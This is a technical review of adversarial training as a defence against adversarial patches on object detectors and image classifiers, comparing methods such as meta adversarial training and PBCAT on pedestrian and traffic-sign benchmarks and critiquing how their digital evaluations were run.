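A set with more kinds of patch should be harder to memorise. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) built such a set for *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, which compares 11 defences. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, and pasted each patch into 1,000 photographs. They then retrained three defences on 60% of the 94,000 images, leaving out the patches from some attacks so that they could test the defences on unfamiliar attacks.

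In this benchmark, the three defences (SAC, NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO) all mark where the patch is. A program then paints over the marked area, and an ordinary detector searches the repaired image for people. The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* explains that Ad-YOLO's "patch" boxes were converted to masks for this purpose. The retraining therefore taught the defences to recognise patches, but it didn't teach a detector to recognise people despite them.

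Retraining raised AP50 by an average of 15.09 points across the three defences and seven attacks. The table gives person AP50 before and after retraining, all in digital tests. The first results column averages the five attacks whose patches were in the training set. The other two columns cover AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, attacks designed for printed clothing, which Zheng and colleagues held out of the training set.

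| Defence | Five attacks in the training set | AdvCloak (held out) | AdvTshirt (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 61.0 → 73.9 | 4.2 → 71.3 | 34.3 → 64.5 |
| Ad-YOLO | 67.6 → 74.2 | 18.3 → 22.4 | 8.2 → 37.5 |
| NAPGuard | 76.2 → 85.6 | 52.2 → 73.2 | 50.2 → 70.9 |

SAC's result against AdvCloak raises the average, and without it the mean gain would be 12.5 points. The gains on the held-out attacks show that variety in the stored set can help against patches outside it. But every defence did worse on these attacks than on those it had trained with. The gap is widest for Ad-YOLO, which finds most patches of the kinds it trained on but has an AP50 of 22.4% against AdvCloak.

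The results also depend on which patches are used for training. Zheng and colleagues repeated the retraining with the APRICOT photographs, and NAPGuard's AP50 fell from 52.2% to 43.9% against AdvCloak and from 50.2% to 41.3% against AdvTshirt. APRICOT's patches create false objects, so they may be poor preparation for patterns that hide people. A patch made for a different purpose can also fool the patch finder itself. Ad-YOLO labelled a patch designed to look like a person to YOLOv2 as a person, so five of six detectors reported the false person slightly more readily with Ad-YOLO than with no defence.

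All these attacks targeted the ordinary detector behind the patch finder. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could get past many of the original defences, but they report no such attacks on the retrained versions. A patch optimised to evade the retrained finder might undo some or all of the 15 points.

### Keeping the patches up to date

Computing a new universal patch from scratch at every training step would keep the patch matched to the current weights, but it would take far too long. Universal adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2018, instead keeps one patch throughout the run. Each step adjusts the patch slightly to increase the loss and updates the weights to reduce it. The patch is never far out of date, but the model trains against only one patch at a time.

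*Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher, 2021) showed that a model can overfit badly to that single patch. The test used a classifier and Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, with a digital patch covering about 14% of each picture. The classifier trained with universal adversarial training was 49% accurate without a patch. Accuracy was still 41% when the attacker's patch started from random noise, as the training patch had, so this test alone would have made the model look robust.

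Metzen and colleagues then tried other attacks. Accuracy fell to 9% when the attack started from a photograph shrunk or cropped to the size of the patch, to 15% when it was restricted to smooth patterns, and to 12% when it started from patches that had worked earlier in the training run. The last result suggests that the model had stopped resisting patterns once the training patch moved away from them. The model had learned to withstand the patches that an optimiser reaches from noise, which are a small part of what an attacker can print.

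### Meta adversarial training, step by step

The remedy that Metzen and colleagues propose, meta adversarial training, keeps a whole pool of patches and updates them during training. Each patch in the pool has a target class, which it tries to make the model report, and a step size between 0.0001 and 0.1. The patches begin either as random noise or as shrunken training photographs. For every training photograph the algorithm goes through four steps:

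1. It draws a patch from the pool and a random position. In the fuller version it draws several and keeps the one that gives the highest loss.
2. It takes a few gradient steps, three or five in the main experiments. Each step shifts every pixel of a copy of the patch by the step size, in the direction that makes the target class more likely.
3. It pastes the improved copy into the photograph and updates the model's weights, with the correct label kept.
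4. It moves the stored patch part of the way towards the improved copy.

The last step is a rule called REPTILE, from research on meta-learning, which looks for starting points from which a few steps of training are enough. If $\Xi$ is the stored patch and $\xi$ the improved copy, the rule is

$$\Xi \leftarrow (1-\sigma)\,\Xi+\sigma\,\xi,$$

with $\sigma=0.25$ in the experiments. Suppose a stored pixel is 0.40 and three gradient steps of 0.1 raise it to 0.70. The model trains on the value 0.70, but the pool keeps $0.75\times0.40+0.25\times0.70=0.475$.

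All three gradient steps use the same photograph, so the improved copy of the patch suits that photograph better than others. Moving the stored patch only a quarter of the way toward the copy limits the influence of any one photograph. Over many updates, changes that help on many photographs accumulate, while those that help on only one tend to cancel. A few steps are enough because the detector's weights change little between updates to the same patch. Using different target classes and step sizes makes the patches less likely to all exploit the same weakness.

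Universal adversarial training is the special case with one patch, one gradient step and $\sigma=1$. The larger pool adds little training time. On Tiny ImageNet, the full method took about two days on one GPU, an hour longer than adversarial training that starts each patch from scratch. Standard training took about 11 hours.

On Tiny ImageNet, a model trained with a pool of 1,000 patches had 59% accuracy without a patch and 53% under the worst attack. Accuracy was 57% under an attack that uses no gradients, so the robustness does not seem to come from making gradients useless to the attacker. A model can still overfit to a large pool if every patch in it starts from the same kind of pattern. When all 1,000 patches began as random noise, accuracy was 56% against attacks that also began from noise but 23% in the worst case.

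### Traffic lights

Metzen and colleagues then trained a detector, YOLOv3, on the Bosch Small Traffic Lights photographs. They pasted a patch covering 0.45% of each picture at a random position that never overlapped a light. The mAP here counts a box as correct at an overlap of only 0.1, so it is not comparable with the mAP in most other studies. All the results are digital:

| Training | No patch | Attack from random noise | Worst attack |
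|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Universal adversarial training | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Meta, one patch, one gradient step | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Meta, ten patches, one gradient step | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Meta, ten patches, three gradient steps | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| The same, starting from photographs | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The five adversarially trained detectors look equally good when tested only with attacks that start from random noise. Under the worst attack, their scores differ, and are higher with a larger pool, more gradient steps, and patches that start from photographs. The weakest version stores a single patch and moves it only a quarter of one gradient step at a time, so the patch is nearly fixed.

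For most of the trained detectors, the most damaging attacks used smooth patterns without fine detail. Camera blur changes such patterns little, so a detector trained only against noisy patches could do well in a digital test but be weakest against the patches that are best preserved when printed and photographed.

Most of the drop in mAP came from false detections of traffic lights. Under attack, the standard detector's recall fell from 0.47 to 0.37, a much smaller drop than in mAP, and the trained detectors kept a recall of 0.42 or more. The patches that lowered mAP often looked like traffic lights. The training mainly taught the detector to ignore such lookalikes, and the test can't measure how well it would detect an object with a patch stuck on it.

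Metzen and colleagues conclude that printed attacks should become considerably more difficult, but they did not print any patches to test this. Their composites were also simplified. They varied the patches' position but never tilted or relit them to match the street.

Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (*Fool the Stoplight*, 2025) printed patches for traffic lights, but none of the detectors they attacked had adversarial training. They placed each patch directly under the light and optimised it to make the detector classify a red light as green. With a patch 80 cm wide, a self-driving research car sometimes misclassified a red light as green and kept its speed.

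This attack also differs from the one that Metzen and colleagues trained against. Here the patch sits next to a real light, grows and shrinks with it in the image, and aims to change its label. False lights were not a threat to the research car, because its software filtered them out using map data and earlier frames. The main benefit of meta adversarial training in the Bosch test would therefore have helped that car little, and the effect of such training on a printed patch under a red light has not been measured.

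## Training on patches regenerated for each image

A method that takes more computation generates a new patch against the current model for every training photograph, as in the original min-max formula, instead of using stored patches. An attack of 25 gradient steps needs 25 passes through the network before each weight update, so training on an attacked photograph takes about 26 times as much computation as training on an ordinary one.

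### Searching for the patch's position

An attacker chooses both what to print on a patch and where to put it. Two studies of image classifiers included the choice of location in training.

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) first tested classifiers trained on faint noise over the whole image. They used digital versions of two known physical attacks, patterned eyeglass frames on faces and stickers on stop signs. Under strong attacks, even the best of these classifiers correctly labelled fewer than 40% of the faces and fewer than 50% of the stop signs.

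They then trained on rectangles that could go anywhere in the picture. Running a full attack at every position would take too long, so their program slides a plain grey rectangle over the picture, finds the place where it raises the loss most, and then optimises a pattern there. A faster version checks just the 10 or 30 positions where the gradient is largest. In the digital sticker attack, the classifier recognised over 90% of the 40 test signs after training with the full search and about 85% with the faster one. The stickers were shaped differently from the training rectangles, so the protection carried over to a somewhat different attack.

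Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, moved the patch while optimising it. After each gradient step, they tried shifting the patch by two pixels and kept the shift if the loss rose. Trying one random direction doubles the number of forward passes, and trying all four multiplies it by five. They tested this on CIFAR10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and on German traffic signs. The patch covered 6.25% of the picture and stayed out of the centre, so it never hid the middle of the object.

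The table gives the share of test images that the classifier got wrong under a digital attack that also searched for the best position. "Equal cost" means every method had 50 forward passes for each training attack.

| Position during training | CIFAR10, 25 steps | CIFAR10, equal cost | Signs, 25 steps | Signs, equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no search | 63.3% | 35.7% | 16.4% | 20.0% |
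| Search in one random direction | 62.8% | 62.8% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Search in all four directions | 45.1% | 56.5% | 10.6% | 23.2% |

When each method gets 25 steps, the full search looks by far the best on CIFAR10. But it uses 125 forward passes, and a random position with 50 passes does better still. So on CIFAR10, it was better to use the computation to improve the pattern than to move it. On the traffic signs, searching in one direction did best for the same amount of computation, so the experiment gives no general rule.

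Covering part of the picture during training is not enough to protect a classifier. One trained with patches of random noise misclassified 99.9% of the CIFAR10 images under the same attack, about as many as one with no defence.

The results also depend heavily on the number of attack steps. Against a CIFAR10 classifier trained with randomly placed patches, a 100-step attack caused errors on 18.1% of images and a 1,000-step attack on 57.2%. Testing with a short attack can therefore make this kind of training look far more effective than it is.

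Rao and colleagues also tested whether training on per-image patches helps against a universal patch. They used a digital patch that pushed CIFAR10 images towards one chosen class. With this patch, the error was 74.8% for a standard classifier and 9.1% for one trained with the full search, which is close to the trained classifier's 8.8% error with no patch. This agrees with the theory that per-image patches are harder to defend against, at least when the universal patch is of the same size and kind.

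### Many objects in one photograph

Both classifier methods place a single patch in each photograph, but a street scene may contain ten people, each of whom could wear one. Li and colleagues calculate that for a photograph with $n$ objects, with $k$ gradient steps and $t$ trial positions, the moving patch of Rao and colleagues would need $nk(1+t)$ passes and the rectangle search of Wu and colleagues would need $n(t+k)$.

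For a photograph of ten people, with 25 steps and four directions, the moving patch takes $10\times25\times5=1{,}250$ passes. The rectangle search, with 30 candidate positions and 30 steps, takes $10\times(30+30)=600$. These counts are somewhat higher than necessary, because a single backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel in the photograph. The program could therefore improve all ten patterns at once and repeat only the position search for each person. That would reduce the counts to 1,025 and 330, still far too many for a training set of over 100,000 photographs. Li and colleagues did not run either method on a detector, so they did not measure how much robustness the extra passes would add.

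The obvious economy is to drop the search. Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021), in *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, tried this as a baseline for a defence of their own. They trained YOLOv3 on the INRIA pedestrian photographs with a fresh patch in the middle of every person, optimised for 30 steps. They then attacked it digitally with per-image patches of increasing strength:

| mAP on INRIA, digital | No patch | Random noise | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
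|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard detector | 87.4% | 84.9% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Per-image training | 88.9% | 95.4% | 90.1% | 77.8% | 67.8% | 48.6% |

The robustness gain is large at every attack strength, but the trained detector's score keeps falling as the number of attack steps increases, and it may fall further beyond 100 steps.

The trained detector also finds people more reliably when they carry a square of random noise than when they carry nothing. Chiang and colleagues suspect it uses the square as a sign that a person is there, since every person in the training composites had one. The effect is even clearer in a run trained with 50-step attacks, where mAP was 82.3% on clean photographs and 97.4% under a 50-step attack. Part of the apparent robustness therefore arises because the patches in the composites reveal where the people are. This doesn't help the detector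 find a real pedestrian without a patch, and it might well mistake a patch on a wall for a person.

### PBCAT step by step

PBCAT, the method of Li and colleagues, avoids both the position search and most of the leak. It trains on the 118,287 photographs of COCO and handles each batch as follows:

1. For every labelled box, the program decides at random, with even odds, whether the object gets a patch. The objects without one help the detector stay accurate on clean scenes.
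2. It places a square at random inside the box, with positions near the centre more likely. The side of the square is about 28% of the box's diagonal.
3. It runs the photograph through the detector and computes the gradient of the loss for every pixel. It divides each square into 8 by 8 cells, averages the size of the gradient in each of the 64, and keeps the 32 cells with the highest averages.
4. It shifts the pixels in those cells by 8/255 in the direction that raises the loss, up to a limit of 64/255 from the original photograph.
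5. It adds faint noise to the whole photograph, with a limit of 4/255.
6. It updates the detector's weights and returns to the same batch. Each batch goes through eight rounds.

For a person whose box is 50 pixels wide and 120 high, the diagonal is 130 pixels, so the square is about 37 pixels wide and covers 22.5% of the box. After the selection, the strong changes cover about 11% of the box, scattered over cells less than five pixels across.

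Random placement weakens the leak because the detector can't infer the edges of the box from the patch's position. The size of the square is still a clue to the size of the box, since it is always the same fraction of the box's diagonal. Dropping half the cells makes the square's outline harder to detect, and because of the even odds in step 1, the absence of a patch doesn't indicate that there is no object.

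The selection in step 3 replaces the position search. A large gradient at some pixels means that a small change to them would change the loss a lot, so the program can estimate which places are vulnerable from one pass instead of testing every position. This estimate can be wrong because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and the patch makes larger ones.

Most of the saving in time comes from free adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training runs several passes to improve the patch and then another to update the weights. PBCAT gets both gradients from the same backward pass, so it updates the patch and the weights together in each round. It also goes through the dataset correspondingly fewer times to limit the total computation. Because the updates happen together, the weights always train against a patch made for slightly older weights. In the published pseudo-code,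 the program also carries the changes to the patch over to the next batch instead of starting from zero, so a photograph's patch contains traces of earlier patches.

Training the detector Faster R-CNN on eight graphics cards took 44 hours with PBCAT, compared with 34 hours for adversarial training on whole-image noise alone. For two other detectors, PBCAT increased training time by nearly half. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to the selection step, which runs on the main processor. They describe the amount of computation as comparable to standard training, but they don't report how long standard training took.

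The limit in step 4 makes these patches quite unlike a sticker. Each pixel can change by at most 64/255, a quarter of the brightness range, so a pixel on a white shirt with a value of 0.90 can fall to 0.65 but cannot turn black. The shirt's folds and shadows also show through the patch, whereas an opaque sticker would cover them. Rao and colleagues let their patches take any colour, but PBCAT's training set excludes most stickers that an attacker would print. The composites are also simplified, because the program doesn't tilt the square or adjust it to the light. Any protection against a real sticker therefore has to come from generalisation beyond the training attacks.

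### Digital results under adaptive attack

Li and colleagues tested for such generalisation with three attacks that hide people, each optimised against the defended detector with full knowledge of it. AdvPatch is the universal patch of Thys and colleagues, pasted into INRIA photographs. The other two are adversarial textures on the clothes of a rendered 3D figure, which stands in front of photographed backgrounds. AdvTexture repeats a pattern over the whole garment, and AdvCaT builds its pattern from camouflage shapes and colours. The table gives person AP50 for Faster R-CNN in these digital tests:

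| Training | No attack (INRIA) | AdvPatch | No attack (rendered) | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 37.3% | 86.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Whole-image noise alone | 95.9% | 56.1% | 92.5% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 92.5% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

PBCAT raises the score under AdvPatch by 40 points and under the two textures by 60 and 56, and lowers it by less than one point on clean INRIA photographs. The texture results are more surprising because the training patches covered about a tenth of a person, while the textures cover nearly all the clothing. None of the ten defences without adversarial training scored above 6% on either texture.

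Training on whole-image noise, without patches, provides 19 of the 40 points gained on AdvPatch, half of the gain on AdvTexture and about 70% of the gain on AdvCaT. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, had poor results with noise training on classifiers.

The backbone, the part of a detector that turns pixels into features, may account for some of the difference. It usually comes from a classifier. PBCAT starts from a backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and Li and colleagues consider this necessary for success. The noise-trained detector in the table comes from earlier work by members of the same group, and PBCAT largely follows that work's training recipe. Li and colleagues also rebuilt another noise-training method without an adversarially trained backbone. It scored 54.6% on AdvPatch and 34.5% on AdvCaT, not far behind, but only 1.4%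 on AdvTexture. The two methods differ in other ways, so the backbone may not explain all of that gap.

The comparison lacks a detector with the hardened backbone and otherwise standard training, so the 40 points reflect the combined effect of the backbone and the training. The difference from noise training is a fairer estimate of what PBCAT's patches add. That difference is 21.5 points on AdvPatch, 29.7 on AdvTexture and 16.8 on AdvCaT.

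The benefit extends to objects other than people. With a separate patch optimised for 200 steps on each object in the COCO test photographs, AP50 averaged over all 80 classes was 18.4% for the standard detector, 30.7% after noise training and 37.8% after PBCAT. Adding patches to noise training therefore raised AP50 by about seven points in this test.

Patches made against the standard detector did little harm when transferred to PBCAT. On INRIA, one such attack left the standard detector at 31.7% and PBCAT at 90.9%. Another, which uses natural-looking patches, left them at 54.4% and 86.3%. An attacker without access to the defended model would probably be limited to these weaker attacks.

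All three adaptive attacks ran with their original settings. Li and colleagues do not report testing PBCAT against attacks with more steps or several restarts. Such a test would be useful, given how far the scores fell under longer attacks in the studies by Rao, Chiang and their colleagues. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are sufficient because printing usually weakens an attack, and they supplement those tests with four videos of people in printed clothing.

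### Which parts of PBCAT help

Li and colleagues also trained Faster R-CNN with parts of the method removed. The first two rows below repeat the standard and noise-trained detectors' results for comparison. All figures are person AP50 in digital tests.

| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Noise alone | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Square patches alone | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
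| Square patches and noise | 72.8% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
| Random half of the cells, and noise | 59.0% | 14.2% | 47.0% |
| Half with the largest gradients, and noise | 77.6% | 60.2% or 63.3% | 56.4% |

Training on square patches alone, the simplest form of the defence, gave no protection. It scored two points below the standard detector on AdvPatch, the kind of attack it should have prepared for. Adding noise raised the score to 72.8%, well above the score for noise alone, so training on patches does help against other patches when combined with noise. Against the textures, however, adding square patches to noise training lowered the score. Only selecting cells by gradient raised it well above that of noise training alone.

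It's hard to say why the patches failed on their own. The limit of 64/255 may have made them too weak to prepare the detector for an opaque patch. Or the hardened backbone may have already been robust, and training on patches alone eroded that robustness while training on noise preserved it. The paper gives this backbone as its general setting but doesn't confirm it for each run, so the versions may not all have started from the same backbone. Repeating the patch-only run with a limit of 1 and a stated backbone would separate these explanations. For now, the 35.4% is evidence against this form of patch training. It doesn't overturn the gains that Chiang and colleagues measured with stronger patches, although those gains include the leak.

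The paper reports two values for the complete method on AdvTexture, 60.2% in the main comparison and 63.3% in the ablation, and does not explain the difference. Three points is small compared with a gain of 60, but it would matter when comparing two similar defences.

Other settings change the score more. The score on AdvPatch is 51.3% when the program keeps 30% of the cells, 77.6% when it keeps 50%, 63.0% when it keeps 70%, and 72.8% when it keeps the whole square. There is no obvious reason why 70% should be worse than both 50% and 100%. Variation between training runs could explain this, and Li and colleagues do not report repeated runs. They also compared these settings on the same three attacks used for the main results. If they chose the settings from these scores, the main results will somewhat overstate how well the method works.

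The size of the training patch matters as well. With squares divided into 16 cells instead of 64, Li and colleagues tried three sizes:

| Side of the square, as a share of the box's diagonal | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 78.3% | 50.8% | 46.2% |
| 42% | 80.4% | 49.1% | 38.5% |
| 57% | 63.4% | 24.6% | 43.6% |

Larger training patches did not prepare a detector better for textures that cover most of a person. Li and colleagues suggest that a large, strong change destroys so much of the object that the detector has little left to learn from. Their faint noise alters the whole object without hiding it, which may be why it helps against textures.

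### Other detectors

The gain on Faster R-CNN doesn't carry over unchanged to other designs. Li and colleagues repeated the training on FCOS, which predicts boxes directly without first proposing regions, and on DN-DETR, which uses a transformer. For both they halved the limit on the patch to 32/255. These are again digital tests with adaptive attacks:

| Detector and training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
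|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, standard | 53.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| FCOS, noise alone | 29.9% | 30.1% | 17.7% |
| FCOS, PBCAT | 58.0% | 55.1% | 26.0% |
| DN-DETR, standard | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| DN-DETR, noise alone | 23.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| DN-DETR, PBCAT | 56.3% | 16.8% | 56.8% |

On AdvPatch, PBCAT improves FCOS by only four points but DN-DETR by 54. The two trained detectors score within two points of each other, so the difference in gains comes almost entirely from the standard detectors. Either standard FCOS resists this patch unusually well, or the attack didn't find a strong patch against it, in which case the true gain is larger than four points. The noise-trained FCOS did far worse than the standard one, which is consistent with a weak attack on the standard one but doesn't prove it.

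FCOS trained with PBCAT is much more robust to AdvTexture than to AdvCaT, while DN-DETR shows the opposite pattern. A good result for one detector on one texture therefore doesn't reliably predict the result for another combination.

Li and colleagues left out the YOLO family because no adversarially trained backbones were available for its current models. Some of them later applied the noise-training recipe to YOLOv8, with a different backbone, in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026). That detector scored 66.3% on clean INRIA photographs, compared with 96.0% for Faster R-CNN with the same kind of training. PBCAT may therefore reduce clean accuracy more on YOLO than the small amount it did on Faster R-CNN.

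### Follow-up tests in 2026

PBCAT still needs to be retested by people who did not develop it. Zheng and colleagues compare 11 defences, but these are all patch finders, methods that use prior knowledge about patches or methods based on generative models, so the comparison leaves out adversarial training of the detector. The closest follow-up is by Zhang and colleagues, but four of its five authors also worked on PBCAT, and its results tables don't include PBCAT.

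It does retest the noise-trained Faster R-CNN, which scored 55.5% on AdvPatch, 29.1% on AdvTexture and 39.6% on AdvCaT in digital tests, all within 1.5 points of the earlier scores. This supports the figures PBCAT was compared with, but not PBCAT's own.

The protection from noise training can be narrow. In the study, the noise-trained detector scored 9.6% against another attack, AdvTshirt, only slightly above the standard detector's 8.9%. AdvTshirt uses a larger patch than AdvPatch and models the bending of a shirt. PBCAT has no published score against AdvTshirt, which would be a good test of whether training on PBCAT's small, flat patches prepares a detector for a large patch on cloth.

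Zhang and colleagues improved the noise-trained detector without training it on patches. Their program splits each picture into fine and coarse detail, blurs regions with unusually strong contrast, and passes the result to the detector. An attacker can avoid the blurring by using a fainter pattern, but the detector was trained on faint patterns. In digital tests with adaptive attacks, the combination scored 88.0% on AdvPatch, 62.0% on AdvTshirt, 70.1% on AdvTexture and 54.6% on AdvCaT.

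On AdvPatch and AdvTexture this is about ten points above PBCAT's published scores, and on AdvCaT it is two points below. The two sets of tests gave similar results for the noise-trained detector, which suggests that they are similar enough for a rough comparison. If so, training on composited patches isn't the only way to reach this level of digital robustness. However, the alternative takes two and a half times as long to use because it runs the detector on four versions of each picture.

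### Training a masking network instead

Retraining a detector may be impractical for someone who has downloaded a finished one. Chiang and colleagues designed their defence for this case. They put a small network in front of the detector and train only that network. It reads the photograph and gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, and the program multiplies the photograph by these values, so a patch with values near 0 turns black before the detector sees it. The attack during training works against both networks together:

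$$\min_{\xi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{p}\, L\big(f_\theta(x'\odot g_\xi(x')),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $x'$ is the photograph with patch $p$ pasted in, $g_\xi$ is the masking network, and $f_\theta$ is the detector, whose weights $\theta$ stay fixed.

On clean COCO images, the masking network barely affected performance, with an mAP of 52.0% compared with 52.3% for YOLOv3 alone. Under a 30-step digital attack with one patch at a random position in each image, YOLOv3 alone scored 26.1%, per-image training of the detector 41.9% and the masking network 46.8%, even though the network had trained against only ten steps.

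On INRIA, the score was 88.3% after 100 attack steps, compared with 48.6% for the detector trained directly. But Chiang and colleagues also adjusted the detector's weights in that experiment, and the leak seems to have returned. The score was 92.2% with squares of random noise and 87.8% without them, perhaps because a blacked-out square in the middle of each person is as good a clue as a patch. With the detector's weights fixed, the corresponding scores were 84.7% and 83.0%, and a 30-step attack reduced the score only to 82.0%. These lower scores are probably a better measure of what the masking network does.

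Its protection also weakened when the patches differed from those in training. Moving them to the bottom of the box, halving their size, enlarging them by an eighth or changing their shape lowered mAP from 88.6% to between 81.0% and 82.5% in 50-step digital attacks. Chiang and colleagues tried a printed universal patch on the street and report that the defence worked in most cases, but give no success rate.

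## Traffic signs: the same detectors on simplified and realistic composites

How much adversarial training appears to help depends on the composites used in testing as well as those used in training. Hingun and colleagues tested the same trained detectors on simplified and realistic composites of traffic signs and got very different results. In 2022 they had attacked only undefended detectors, and they added the defence in a 2023 revision.

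### The training recipe

They used three detectors: Faster R-CNN; YOLOF, which predicts boxes in a single stage; and DINO, which uses a transformer. All three learned from the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, a separate collection from the street photographs in REAP. The adversarial training follows the per-image approach, with a shortcut:

1. The program makes a separate patch for each sign and puts it at a random location, so that the detector can't get used to one position.
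2. It improves the patch with five gradient steps of an attack called DPatch, which raises the detector's whole training loss, including the errors in its boxes.
3. It updates the detector's weights on the composite.
4. It saves the patch and uses it as the starting point in the next pass through the dataset.

Five steps take far less computation than the 25 or 30 in the methods described earlier, but they produce a weak patch when starting from scratch. Because the patches are saved, each one gets about 50 steps over ten passes through the dataset, although the detector's weights keep changing between updates. Meta adversarial training also saves patches, but in a shared pool instead of one per sign.

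Hingun and colleagues don't specify how they warped and relit the patches during training. Their appendix gives only the attacks' default settings, which rotate the patch by up to 15 degrees and make no random changes to its colour. REAP's warp needs the outline of each sign, but the training dataset has only bounding boxes, so the training composites were probably simplified. If so, the experiment shows how well training on simplified composites works on realistic ones, but not whether training on realistic ones would work better.

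### Two tests of the same detectors

The main comparison uses REAP-S, the version of the benchmark with 11 groups of signs. For each group, the attacker optimises one universal patch on 50 photographs, with full knowledge of the detector, and tests it on the rest. The simplified test replaces the real signs with one clean drawing per group and does not account for lighting. Hingun and colleagues set the confidence thresholds so that each detector misses about the same share of unpatched signs in both tests. The standard Faster R-CNN misses 19.8% of the drawings and 20.2% of the real signs.

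The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over the 11 groups. All the results are digital.

| Patch and detector | Simplified, standard | Simplified, trained | Realistic, standard | Realistic, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One patch, 10 by 10 inches** | | | | |
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 43.9% | 39.2% | 5.1% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 73.4% | 38.9% | 12.7% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 22.6% | 28.0% | 0.1% |
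| **One patch, 10 by 20 inches** | | | | |
| Faster R-CNN | 88.3% | 77.3% | 56.1% | 23.5% |
| YOLOF | 91.1% | 81.7% | 52.8% | 34.7% |
| DINO | 72.6% | 33.9% | 38.4% | 0.1% |
| **Two patches, 10 by 20 inches each** | | | | |
| Faster R-CNN | 99.6% | 98.8% | 82.0% | 53.6% |
| YOLOF | 100.0% | 98.9% | 86.1% | 64.3% |
| DINO | 96.4% | 52.7% | 83.5% | 4.3% |

On realistic composites, adversarial training almost stops the smallest patch, which covers about 9% of a 36-inch stop sign. The pair of larger patches covers about 37% of the sign and still defeats the trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOF more than half the time.

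The two tests lead to opposite conclusions about the same Faster R-CNN detectors when they are attacked with the pair of patches. On the simplified composites, adversarial training lowers the ASR by only 0.8 points, from 99.6% to 98.8%, and the defence looks worthless. On the realistic composites, it lowers the ASR by 28.4 points, from 82.0% to 53.6%.

A ceiling effect explains part of this. If the attack is so strong that nearly every patched sign scores far below the detection threshold, the training can raise their scores meaningfully without changing the ASR. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the training raises the detector's confidence in every patched sign by 0.2. The detector now finds a sign that scored 0.35, because its score rises to 0.55, but still misses one that scored 0.05 and now scores 0.25.

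But the two tests' results also differ where there is no ceiling effect. With the smallest patch, adversarial training removes 40% of the successful attacks on Faster R-CNN in the simplified test and 87% in the realistic one. The proportion removed is higher in the realistic test in all nine comparisons in the table.

Patches may succeed more often on the simplified composites for several reasons. The detectors were trained on photographs, so a spotless drawing of a sign is unlike their training data. Every simplified composite uses the same drawing, so the attacker can tailor the patch to that exact sign. The patch also keeps its full contrast because it is not relit to match the scene. Hingun and colleagues emphasise the contrast, but when they turned off relighting in REAP, the ASR of the standard detectors rose by less than half of the gap between the two tests.

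The simplified test also changes which signs look most vulnerable. For the standard Faster R-CNN and the smallest patch, the simplified test gives an ASR of 97.5% for stop signs and 50.8% for medium-sized rectangular signs. The realistic test reverses the order, with 27.7% for stop signs and 34.0% for the rectangular signs, so no fixed correction to the simplified scores could recover the realistic ones.

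A detector that passed a harsh test would deserve some trust, but a failure is much less informative. Someone who tested the trained Faster R-CNN only on drawings with large patches would discard a defence that prevents about a third of the successful attacks on realistic composites. A test can compare defences only if the attack sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails against the standard detector.

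The realistic test may also misestimate how often printed patches succeed. Hingun and colleagues photographed printed patches to check the position and colours of their composites, but report no detection rates for the trained detectors on those photographs. If a real print kept more contrast than REAP's relighting allows, it might fool the trained Faster R-CNN more than 53.6% of the time.

The averages also combine very different results for different signs, and they weight each group equally, however many signs it contains. A patch of fixed size covers more of a small sign. The 10-inch patch covers 23% of a small rectangular sign, and its ASR there against the trained Faster R-CNN is 14.3%, compared with 2.0% on stop signs. Against the trained YOLOF, its ASR is 31.8% on small diamond-shaped signs and 1.7% on stop signs.

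### When a patch helps the detector

Hingun and colleagues repeated the realistic test on the main version of REAP, which has 100 types of sign. There the attacker had only five photographs per type for optimising the patch. This table gives the false negative rate (FNR), again in digital tests:

| Patch | Faster R-CNN, standard | Faster R-CNN, trained | YOLOF, standard | YOLOF, trained | DINO, standard | DINO, trained |
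|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 3.1% | 18.5% | 21.0% | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| 10 × 10 inches | 15.4% | 3.8% | 33.7% | 22.5% | 32.0% | 1.8% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 22.4% | 6.1% | 42.7% | 27.1% | 35.4% | 1.2% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 50.0% | 13.9% | 72.8% | 57.7% | 62.8% | 3.6% |

The trained DINO misses 9.4% of signs without a patch but only 1.2% to 3.6% of signs with one, so an attacker who put a patch on a sign would make this detector more likely to detect the sign.

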